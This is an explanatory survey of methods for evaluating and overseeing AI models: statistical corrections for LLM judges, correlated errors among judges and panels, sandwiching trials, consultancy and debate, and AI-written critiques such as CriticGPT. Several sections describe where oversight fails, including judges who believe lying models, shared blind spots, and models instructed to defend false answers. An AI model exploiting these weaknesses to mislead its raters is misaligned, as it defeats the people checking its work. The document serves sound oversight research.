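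The problem was that the judge could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's TPR exceeded its FPR by only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and by 0.38 on Qwen's. Measuring the rates separately for each model removed the confident mistake, but the resulting interval ran from Gemma being 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's J (TPR − FPR) for each model and the difference between models, all with confidence intervals. A large difference is a good reason not to share rates, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. On maths questions, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and the difference in J could plausibly have been zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 9 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

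### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can avoid assuming that old error rates still hold by labelling a random sample of the outputs being scored. In prediction-powered inference (PPI), the judge checks everything, experts label the sample, and the average difference between the experts' labels and the judge's verdicts corrects the score. Counting a correct or accepted output as 1 and a flawed or rejected one as 0, the estimate is

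(judge's average on the unlabelled outputs) + (average of gold label − judge's verdict on the labelled sample)

Return to the 10,000 proofs, of which the judge accepts 42.4%, and suppose experts label another 200 drawn at random from the same batch.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 47 | 13 | 60 |
| Flawed | 37 | 103 | 140 |
| Total | 84 | 116 | 200 |

The judge wrongly accepted 37 proofs and wrongly rejected 13, so the average difference is (13 − 37)/200 = −0.12. The corrected estimate is 0.424 − 0.12 = 0.304, or 30.4%. This calculation doesn't require the judge's TPR or FPR.

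A refinement called PPI++ decides how much weight to give the judge:

(average gold label) + λ × (judge's average on the unlabelled outputs − judge's average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value for this judge is about 0.44. If the judge had accepted only 38% of the labelled sample, compared with 42.4% of the other proofs, the sample would probably contain a smaller share of valid proofs than the rest. PPI++ would therefore raise the experts' figure by 0.44 × 4.4, or about 2 percentage points.

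Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimator in large samples. They also proved that PPI++ with the best λ has the smallest variance possible for yes-or-no labels without further assumptions. Their formulas give these margins of error for the example.

| Method, using the same 200 gold labels | 95% margin of error |
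|---|---|
| Count the gold labels and ignore the judge | ±6.4 points |
| Correct with the judge's TPR and FPR | ±11.6 points |
| PPI | ±6.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.6 points |

Here, ordinary PPI does slightly worse than ignoring the judge, and PPI++ does slightly better. Matching the PPI++ margin of ±5.6 points without a judge would require experts to label about 260 proofs instead of 200, so 10,000 verdicts from a judge this inaccurate help about as much as 60 more expert labels.

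PPI depends on the labelled sample being representative. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3 that scored a model whose true accuracy was 50%. If the labelled outputs come from an older, harder batch on which only 25% are correct, PPI gives 40%, while the Rogan-Gladen estimator still gives 50% because the judge's error rates are the same on both batches. The Rogan-Gladen estimator can fail when those rates change, which a developer can't prevent. PPI++ is usually the better default because a developer can make sure the sample is representative by drawing it at random from the current outputs.

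A random sample can still be unrepresentative by chance. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 15 points instead of 4.8, and its confidence interval did not include the true difference.

### Keeping the error rates within bounds

With very few gold labels, estimates of a judge's error rates can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by setting bounds that rule out implausible rates. Within those bounds, the method searches for the combination of true score, true positive rate and false positive rate that makes the observed labels and verdicts most likely.

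The bounds come from the labelled sample. For example, if the judge accepted 12 of 15 valid proofs, the method would use only true positive rates between about 65% and 88%. This range is a 75% credible interval, so the true rate has a 75% chance of lying inside it, given the data and no strong prior view. More labels make the interval narrower.

Shen's team tested the method on toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a chatbot. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods. A version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence and estimated each group's error rates separately lowered it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. In terms of the typical error, rather than its square, these reductions are up to about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when there were fewest labels.

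The method introduces some bias. If the bounds exclude the judge's true error rates, the estimate will be off, and having the judge check more outputs won't fix it. When failures are rare, a wrong bound on how often the judge rejects acceptable outputs does the most damage, because nearly all outputs are acceptable. The theoretical analysis covers only fixed error rates, not intervals estimated from labels that the method then reuses, so the evidence that those intervals work is experimental.

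### Why a judge can't replace most gold labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can more than halve the number of gold labels needed, however many outputs the judge checks.

The theorem makes four assumptions:

- Gold labels and the judge's verdicts are both yes-or-no.
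- Experts label outputs chosen uniformly at random.
- The correction is unbiased, so it gives the right answer on average whatever the judge's error rates are.
- The judge agrees with the gold labels at least half the time, but no more often than the model is correct.

To prove this, Dorner and colleagues first show that even the best unbiased method, PPI++, makes each gold label worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the gold labels and the judge's verdicts. They then show that under the last assumption, ρ² can't exceed one half, so each gold label is worth at most two.

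Intuitively, a strong model makes few mistakes, and a judge that makes just as many can't pick them out cleanly. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 questions and a judge's verdicts are also right on 90. At best, the judge rejects all 10 wrong answers but also rejects 10 right ones, so half of its rejections are false alarms. Then ρ² is 0.44, and each gold label is worth up to 1.8. At worst, the judge reaches 90% by accepting every answer, and its verdicts give no help in finding the wrong ones.

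In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues had models judge each other on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by marking each model's answers against the judge's own. With the judge's help, each gold label was worth less than two labels without it, often much less, except when the leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. When GPT-4 judged chatbot answers on MT-Bench, the value came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's confidence instead of a plain yes or no helped a little. Llama 3.1 405B then slightly passed the limit when it judged a model about five points less accurate than itself, but not when it judged a stronger one.

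Developers can save more gold labels when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the model's mistakes, the limit rises to 2/ε, so a judge with a tenth as many mistakes could in principle make each gold label worth 20. Judging could be easier if experts have written specific criteria for the judge, or if there is plenty of data to train a specialised one. Weaker models are also easier to judge, and many companies use them because they're cheap.

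Other ways around the theorem look less promising. The theorem assumes uniform sampling, so it does not apply when people label more of the outputs on which the judge is unsure. But in Dorner's tests on strong models, adding a judge to that kind of sampling still rarely more than doubled the value of a label. The theorem also does not cover methods that accept some bias, like Shen's, but their measured gains are modest.

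Even a factor of two can save a lot of expert time. At First Proof's rate of a day and a half per proof, needing 100 labels instead of 200 would save about 150 expert-days. But judges probably won't replace experts soon, at least for evaluating the strongest models. The theorem covers only the number of expert labels needed to measure an average score, so a judge can still be useful for finding errors that an expert then confirms.

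### When the judge and the model make the same mistake

Developers often have one model judge another's outputs and send only disagreements to a person. This misses every shared error, where the judge accepts a wrong output.

The number of shared errors depends on how accurate the two models are and how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose two models check the same false claims, one accepting 10% of them and the other 20%. If their mistakes are independent, they both accept 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. But if the more accurate model makes only mistakes that the other also makes, they both accept 10%. In general, when two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes have correlation ρ, the share they both accept is

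p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models have error rates of 10% and 20%, they are both wrong on 2% + 12% × ρ of items, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, that is 5.6% of items, so the less accurate model would disagree with only 44% of the more accurate model's mistakes, compared with 80% if their errors were independent.

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, and so did more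 accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Their measure of similarity resembles Cohen's kappa but adjusts for each model's accuracy and uses the probability the model assigns to each option. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the main cause of the trend.

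Wrong answer keys could explain part of this, because two good models that give the correct answer would both be marked wrong. The evidence also includes no model newer than early 2025. But the trend is worrying for oversight, since developers will want to rely on judges most when models become too capable for people to check.

Shared errors also distort judges' scores. When Kim and colleagues graded models using another model's answers as the key, the scores were too high for less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the judge, and too low for more accurate ones.

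A judge's mistakes can reverse a ranking of models. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B also get those 80 right, and of the other 20, A gets 5 right and B gets 15. Model A repeats 15 of the judge's mistakes, so it matches the judge on 95 questions. Model B repeats only 5, so it matches on 85. The judge therefore scores A at 95% and B at 85%, but their true accuracies are 85% and 95%. Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if every model being judged is right wherever the judge is.

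Using a different model as the judge is not enough to prevent favouritism. Goel and colleagues had nine judges, working without an answer key, mark written answers from 39 models, and the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Qwen2.5-72B rated the small Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama 3.1 70B as 67%, although Llama was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Scores still correlated with similarity after the researchers controlled for accuracy, at 0.35 to 0.65 depending on the judge. This doesn't prove that similarity caused the higher scores, because nobody can yet make a model less similar to another without also changing its capability.

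### Do different model families help?

One possible remedy is to choose a judge from a different model family. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested this with 15 openly available models from five families. Pairs of models checked the same true and false statements from five datasets. The study measured false agreement, the share of false statements that both models accepted. It used both the models' answers and probes, which are simple classifiers trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true.

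The family comparison used two kinds of probe. Mistakes were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family, but false agreement was nearly the same.

| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of mistakes, first probe type | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False agreement, first probe type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation of mistakes, second probe type | 0.42 | 0.35 |
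| False agreement, second probe type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

One reason is that correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest comes from each model's own error rate, which pairing models from different families doesn't reduce. The comparison was also slightly unfair to mixed pairs, because two families had only one model each, and these relatively inaccurate models could appear only in mixed pairs. Leaving those families out removed the difference in accuracy, but mixing families then lowered false agreement by at most about one point. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure specific pairs, and to prioritize a judge's accuracy over whether it comes from a different family.

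Accuracy also explains why probes did better than the models' own answers. When the researchers adjusted the answers so that both methods accepted the same number of statements, false agreement was 13.3% for the answers and 9.1% for the first type of probe. The probes made fewer mistakes, although their mistakes were at least as correlated as those in the answers.

Labelling errors are unlikely to explain the correlation. For the first type of probe, it was 0.36 on carefully curated statements with hardly any errors, and only 0.19 on the dataset with the most errors.

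Developers can detect some shared errors without gold labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired statements so that exactly one was true, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "smaller". If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. Suppose they both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also both accept the true one. From these 6 shared contradictions, developers can conclude that the false agreement rate is at least 6%. They would miss the other 4 errors, because in each of those pairs at least one model accepts only the false statement. Finding no shared contradictions is therefore weak evidence that two models share no errors, especially if developers have trained them to be consistent.

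On three of the datasets, 8–37% of the statements that two models' adjusted answers both accepted were false, and contradictions could prove only 2–11% false. The statements were simple and the models answered without reasoning first, so these rates may not apply to a strong judge that reasons at length. But errors could overlap more when a judge reads a model's persuasive output instead of a fixed statement.

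### Panels of judges

Adding more judges runs into the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, assembled nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, they decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The gold label was the majority answer of 100 people. If k judges' mistakes have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth about

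k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

independent votes. The average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6.

The majority vote of the panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had made their errors independently, at the same rates, the majority would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items in the main test, and when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

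Some of these apparent mistakes may be reasonable disagreements, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people were divided. Identifying the best judge afterwards is also easier than picking it in advance. But on RewardBench, where the nine judges chose between two answers, they also provided only as much information as two independent votes. Statistical methods that gave better judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

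Weak judges can help developers who have gold labels estimate how confident to be in a verdict. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, used labelled comparisons to learn how much to trust each judge, then combined the votes into a probability that an answer was the better one. A judge that is reliably wrong 70% of the time is as informative as one that is right 70% of the time, because the method can reverse its vote. A weak judge's disagreement can also mark a difficult item. On each of four benchmarks, keeping all the judges gave better probabilities than keeping only the five most accurate, although dropping weak judges sometimes improved accuracy.

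On JudgeBench, Li's full panel has an average loss of 0.016, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98%. This is far better than one would expect from judges that share as many errors as Kohli's, so the size of the advantage needs confirmation. But Li's approach differs from Kohli's in an important way, because it uses gold labels to learn from the judges' mistakes, whereas a majority vote counts mistaken votes the same as correct ones.

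Gold labels also protect the corrected score from errors that all the judges share, provided experts label some of the outputs on which the judges agree. Developers will never see these errors if they send experts only the outputs on which the judges disagree. In Kohli's main test, a random sample of 100 unanimous verdicts would contain about nine shared errors, and PPI would subtract them from the score.

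## Running a trial where the truth is known

Developers can also use gold labels to test a whole method of supervision. Suppose a developer wants people with no legal training to check a model's legal advice by cross-examining the model. The developer can first try this on questions that lawyers have already settled, and count how often the participants reach the right answer. Researchers call such a trial sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of the participants and that of the experts. Ajeya Cotra proposed the design in 2021, and Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in 2022.

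### The procedure

1. The organisers choose a task that experts can settle and the participants cannot. The model should have most of the knowledge the task needs but still make frequent mistakes when someone simply asks it.
2. The participants supervise the model with the method under test. They get no help from experts, including anything that experts have written on the subject.
3. The organisers keep the answers hidden, so the participants have to decide for themselves when to trust a result.
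4. Experts or an answer key then score the results. Ideally, the organisers also measure how well the model does when experts supervise it.
5. If the participants did badly, the organisers change the method and run the trial again.

The aim is a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to grade the participants' work once a model knows more than any expert.

In the full version, the participants train or instruct the model until it does the task well on its own. Bowman's team limited participants to chatting with the model and used existing answer keys instead of experts. Datasets such as GPQA and FindTheFlaws can supply material for these trials.

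A success shows that people can use the method to make up for a particular lack of knowledge or time. It is weaker evidence that the method would work on tasks beyond every expert. The gap between a layperson and a surgeon may be unlike the gap between a surgeon and a future model, and a model that deliberately misleads its supervisors may be much harder to question than one that is merely unreliable. Experts also can't mark mistakes they would make themselves. Failures probably carry over to these harder tasks better than successes do. If people using the method can't catch mistakes that an expert could explain, there is little reason to expect it to help them catch mistakes that no expert understands.

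### Chatting with an unreliable assistant

Bowman and colleagues used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and QuALITY, with four options per question. Many MMLU questions need specialised knowledge. QuALITY asks about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and the participants had five minutes per question, too little time to read the story. Five people worked on each test, answering 100 questions with the help of a 52-billion-parameter chat model and then another 100 alone.

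| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with model, weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

A person working with the model beat both the person alone and the model alone by about ten points or more on each test. But the participants also became overconfident on some questions. When their combined vote reached 99% confidence, the highest the scale allowed, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% of the time on QuALITY.

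The table leaves out one person from each group of five. These two scored 84% and 89% without help, well above the model, so excluding them makes sense for a sandwiching trial, but it also removes the people the assistant was least likely to help. The organisers also revealed the right answer after each question so that participants could learn how to question the model effectively. This feedback wouldn't be available in real use, but it doesn't seem to have mattered much, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7% between the first and second half of the assisted questions.

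### What the participants already knew

A person can do well in such a trial without catching any of the model's mistakes. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Bowman's transcripts and found that longer conversations were associated with worse results on MMLU. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and did best when they sent none. The same pattern appeared in a replication with a stronger model. Recchia's team suggest that many participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise trusted the model.

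Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations anyway, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. But a rough calculation supports the suggestion. If people know the answer to a share k of the questions and guess the rest, an unaided score of 57.2% on four options implies that k is about 43%. If they trust the model on everything else, and it is right 57.2% of the time there, they will score

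0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 0.76

The participants scored 75.4%. The close match is partly luck, because the model was probably less accurate on the questions that people couldn't answer, while good questioning could draw better answers out of it. Still, the whole gain on MMLU could have come from combining the participants' partial knowledge with the model's.

That kind of gain shrinks as models improve. Under the same assumptions, the team's advantage over a model with accuracy m is k × (1 − m). This is 18 points for Bowman's model but 2 points for a model that is right 95% of the time. The advantage disappears if the model can already answer every question the person can.

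Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on QuALITY. The participants on that task described something closer to real checking. They asked the model for a quotation supporting its answer and then searched the story for it, which would expose an invented quotation.

### Cross-examining a model that is right three times in four

The longer version of *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a new trial that Recchia's team ran on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban to reduce the role of prior knowledge. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. The team chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of the four. They told participants that the assistant was usually but not always right, and taught them the questioning strategies that had seemed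 to work for Bowman's participants. Half the participants could also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| After a conversation | 69% |
| After both arguments and a conversation | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Participants who only had a conversation did significantly worse than the model (p = 0.003). Those who also saw both arguments did about as well as the model, but the two groups did not differ significantly from each other. A possible £6 bonus for good questioning strategies made no difference.

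The overall accuracy of 71% combines two kinds of mistake. The model's direct answer was wrong 192 times, once for each participant, and participants still got 72 of those questions right. They also got about 100 of the 576 questions that the model had answered correctly wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* calls following a model when it is wrong over-reliance and ignoring it when it is right under-reliance. Both were common in this trial. Treated as raters, the participants had a true positive rate of about 82% and a true negative rate of 37.5%.

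The 37.5% figure overstates how well participants overcame the model's mistakes. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model changed its mind and argued for the right answer during the conversation. In another 12, the participant gained nothing useful, made a slip, broke the rules or already knew the answer. In the remaining 40, about a fifth of the model's mistakes, participants got to the right answer by catching contradictions or piecing together what the model told them. A model whose false beliefs are consistent would be harder to catch this way.

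The most hopeful result is that participants who had read both arguments did better than the others on questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). Recchia and colleagues did not find that reading arguments on both sides also made people doubt good answers. They hadn't planned this comparison in advance, so it needs repeating.

### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

These participants spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and couldn't look anything up, so Recchia's team ran a second trial that allowed more time and online research. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, revised their estimate, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI. Half the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what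 to look up. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

The suggestions didn't help. Participants who received them scored 73%, the others scored 74%, and accepting every one of GPT-4's answers would have scored 75%. Among the first 67 people, those with suggestions did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). After the organisers offered $15 for each correct answer and relaxed the rule about using the full 20 minutes, there was no clear difference among the remaining 39 people.

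More worryingly, research made people in both groups more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when it was wrong. One participant who had found nothing that contradicted the model wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct."

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A related problem is automation bias, in which people assume a machine is right and pay too little attention to signs that it isn't. For example, someone may become more confident in a legal answer because the rule it cites exists, even though the model misapplied the rule. The research suggestions did little to prevent this. Experts thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

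Bias may not be the whole explanation. GPT-4 probably failed on questions where the easiest material to find supports the wrong answer, and that material could mislead an open-minded person too. There were also only twelve such questions, so a few unusual ones could have a large effect.

A small comparison group suggests that GPT-4's answers added little. Ten people who researched the questions without seeing any AI output also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main trial, so non-experts can find at least some of the answers that people in the main trial missed. But two others scored only 50% and 58%, and ten people are too few to show whether seeing the model's answers lowered scores in the main trial.

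### Does the method reward a truthful model?

All these trials measure how often people end up with the right answer. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) object that a method can do well on this measure without providing any oversight. In their example, a judge believes whatever answer the model chooses to defend. Current models usually defend the right answer, so the judge is usually right, but the judge would believe a wrong answer just as readily.

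They propose measuring the agent score difference instead:

ASD = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false)

Here p_true is the probability the judge gives to the true answer after the model has argued for it, and p_false is the probability it gives to the false answer after the model has argued for that. The two don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. If the judge believes a truthful model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the score is ln(0.8) − ln(0.6), or about 0.29. A score of zero means the judge is as likely to believe the model when it lies as when it tells the truth.

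The most accurate method can still do worst on this score difference. Suppose a model argues for the true answer 90% of the time. A rater who always believes the model will be right 90% of the time, but with a score difference of zero. A second rater, who believes true answers with probability 0.8 and false ones with probability 0.3, will be right only 79% of the time, but with a score difference of 0.98. If training then rewards the model for being believed, true answers get more reward than false ones only with the second rater. If the model starts arguing for false answers half the time, the first rater's accuracy falls to 50%, and the second's only to 75%.

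The right measure depends on how the verdicts will be used. A hospital that wants correct answers from a fixed model should care about accuracy, while a developer who will train on the verdicts should also care about the score difference.

Sudhir's team tried the measure on 100 primary-school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, arguing for the answers. Their version of the score was 2 × (p_true − p_false), so the maximum was 2. Judging without an argument scored 1.24, and reading a single argument scored 1.23. Consultancy, in which the judge could question a model that argued for one answer, scored 0.28 to 0.37, so the judge believed truthful consultants only 14 to 18 percentage points more than lying ones. Debate scored highest, at about 1.4.

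Sudhir and colleagues suggest that questioning the consultant may have made the judge easier to manipulate. However, the consultants were also told that their arguments didn't have to be correct, which may account for some of the drop. The experiment was small, and the models that lied were ordinary ones told to argue for a wrong answer. A model that had learned to deceive might be more convincing. The averages could also hide a few cases in which lying is highly rewarded.

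### Helping people specify software

People can also supervise a model before it does the work, by telling it more precisely what they want. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) applied sandwiching to this problem in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. Their users wanted a website but couldn't write a professional specification for it. The method breaks the specification into a tree of small decisions and asks the user to choose or rank options. Users can also reply that they don't care or don't know, and their answers shape the later questions.

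The organisers built 37 target specifications from real websites. The model writing the new specification worked only from a short request, such as one for a recipe-sharing platform, and what it learned from the user. The score is the share of the target's requirements that the finished specification met.

| Model writing the specification | No interaction | Free conversation | Step-by-step questions |
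|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Zhou and colleagues report that step-by-step questions improved the result by up to 54% over free conversation, with the largest gain for Gemini. Compared with letting the model write the document straight away, the improvement was 19% for Gemini and only about 4% for Claude. Free conversation made the result worse for two of the three models.

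DeepSeek-R1 simulated the users behind these figures. It received the target specification and played a non-expert who wanted that website. One hired human non-expert also worked through ten cases, and the scores rose as that person answered more questions. This is encouraging, but a test with one person is little evidence of how well people in general would do.

Zhou's team also trained the model that asks the questions, which is closer to the full version of sandwiching. Rewarding the model when the simulated users gave fewer "don't care" replies raised the average score only from 0.527 to 0.536. Adding rewards based on the target specification raised the score to 0.559.

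Success here would not show that people can catch a model's mistakes. Users know what they want, even if they need help expressing it, whereas participants with a legal question don't know the answer.

### Designing the next trial

A trial should first compare an oversight method with simply trusting the model, because beating unaided people is too easy. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people with AI usually did better than people alone, but on average did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In one medical trial it describes, physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% and physicians without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. For questions with a definite answer, a suitable baseline is open consultancy, in which the model argues for whichever answer it chooses. Recchia's team knew of no published trial with a frontier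 model in which human raters using another method had beaten that baseline.

Trials should also report people's accuracy separately for when the model is right and when it is wrong, because their overall accuracy depends on how often the model is right. The table applies the rates from the GPT-3.5 trial, in which participants answered 82% of questions correctly when the model was right and 37.5% when it was wrong.

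| Share of model's answers that are right | Trusting the model | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 68% | 68% | 68% |
| 75% | 75% | 71% |
| 95% | 95% | 80% |

The same participants look helpful when half the model's answers are wrong and harmful when a quarter are. Many trials of consultancy assign the model a wrong answer half the time, which gives plenty of mistakes to study but makes trusting the model look much worse than it would be in practice. If a trial reports separate accuracy rates for right and wrong answers, readers can calculate the result for a more realistic mix, although participants may become more trusting when they see fewer mistakes.

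The questions should vary in difficulty, since a method may work only where participants can do part of the task themselves. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), Riedl and Weidmann analysed 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, and found that people chatting with GPT-4o beat GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions that the AI couldn't solve by itself. These people had scored 55.5% alone on multiple-choice questions and could probably follow much of the reasoning. Recchia's participants scored the same alone, but they had only two options, so guessing would have given 50%. In a second dataset that Riedl and Weidmann analysed, people who read fixed advice and couldn't reply did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

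Organisers can measure how well participants do alone by asking for their answers before showing them any AI output. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in trials with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, and found that debate improved on participants' initial answers but consultancy didn't.

Finally, a trial that succeeds with one model needs to be repeated with a stronger one, because the advantage may shrink, as it did on MMLU, or reverse. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) shows mathematically that a more capable AI can make a human-AI team less accurate when the AI's evidence largely overlaps with the person's. For instance, if a physician and an AI rely on the same misleading symptom, the physician may treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation and count the symptom twice.

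As with GPQA, a stronger model may make too few mistakes to test people on, so organisers need harder questions or many more of them. If they instead tell the model to defend wrong answers, they should report those cases separately from mistakes it makes on its own.

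## Giving human raters AI help

Participants in most of these trials had to question a model to get help. Developers have also built help into the rating task. A model can list the faults in an output, rate the outputs where its confidence is high and leave the rest to people, or argue against another model while the rater watches. Critiques and debate rely on specific points being easier to check than whole outputs. A rater who would never have thought about the speed of SHA-256 can look it up once a model's critique mentions it. Dividing the outputs between people and a model relies on the two making different mistakes.

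### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise summaries and tested whether its critiques helped people find flaws. Raters saw a passage and a summary of one aspect of it, and wrote down every flaw they could find. Some also saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt with a click and edit. On summaries the model had written, raters found something to criticise 54% of the time without help and 78% with it.

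That increase could have come from raters accepting bad critiques. To check, Saunders's team had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Raters found the planted flaw 27% of the time without help and 45% with it. The people who wrote the summaries judged 73% of the critiques written without help to be valid, and 71% of those written with it. But raters wrote more critiques when they had help, so these figures imply that the number of invalid critiques per summary rose from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

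Summaries aren't especially hard to judge. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) points out that people understand the task well and need only about ten minutes per summary. The raters could probably have found most of the flaws themselves, and the critiques made up for a lack of attention more than a lack of ability. The model was better at recognising that a summary was flawed than at explaining the flaw, and this gap didn't clearly shrink in larger models.

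### Planting bugs to train CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried the same idea on computer code. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that quotes parts of a program and comments on what is wrong with them. Most of the training data came from this procedure:

1. A contractor takes a program written by ChatGPT, adds a subtle bug and describes it as if they had caught it in a code review.
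2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. Models write several critiques of the program. The contractor rates each one on whether it mentions the planted bug, misses other serious problems or invents problems.
4. A reward model learns to predict the overall ratings, and the critic trains against it.

The planted bug gives contractors something definite to look for. When programs had no planted bug, contractors often disagreed about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unmodified programs did much worse.

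In one test, a program was supposed to open only files inside a folder named "/safedir". It accepted any path starting with those letters, so it would also open a file in "/safedir-old". CriticGPT found this security flaw, although it exaggerated the importance of other issues in the program.

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than the contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues thought this was mainly because the contractors made fewer comments, and secondarily because they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries. On programs with naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. People had already caught all of these natural bugs, so the test left out the bugs that are hardest for people to see.

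CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a rater had called flawless. When it reported a fault in one of these answers, a second rater who read the critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Still, most of these tasks weren't about code, so its skill carried over to some extent.

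### Real bugs and invented ones

A critic that makes more comments catches more bugs and also invents more. McAleese's team controlled this by generating 28 critiques of each program and choosing the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

Suppose a short critique scores 2.0 and comments on two passages, while a longer one scores 1.4 and comments on five. A bonus of 0.1 per passage puts the short critique ahead, 2.2 to 1.9, while a bonus of 0.3 puts the longer one ahead, 2.9 to 2.6. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which bonus would produce the best training labels, because testing each one would have meant repeating the whole training process.

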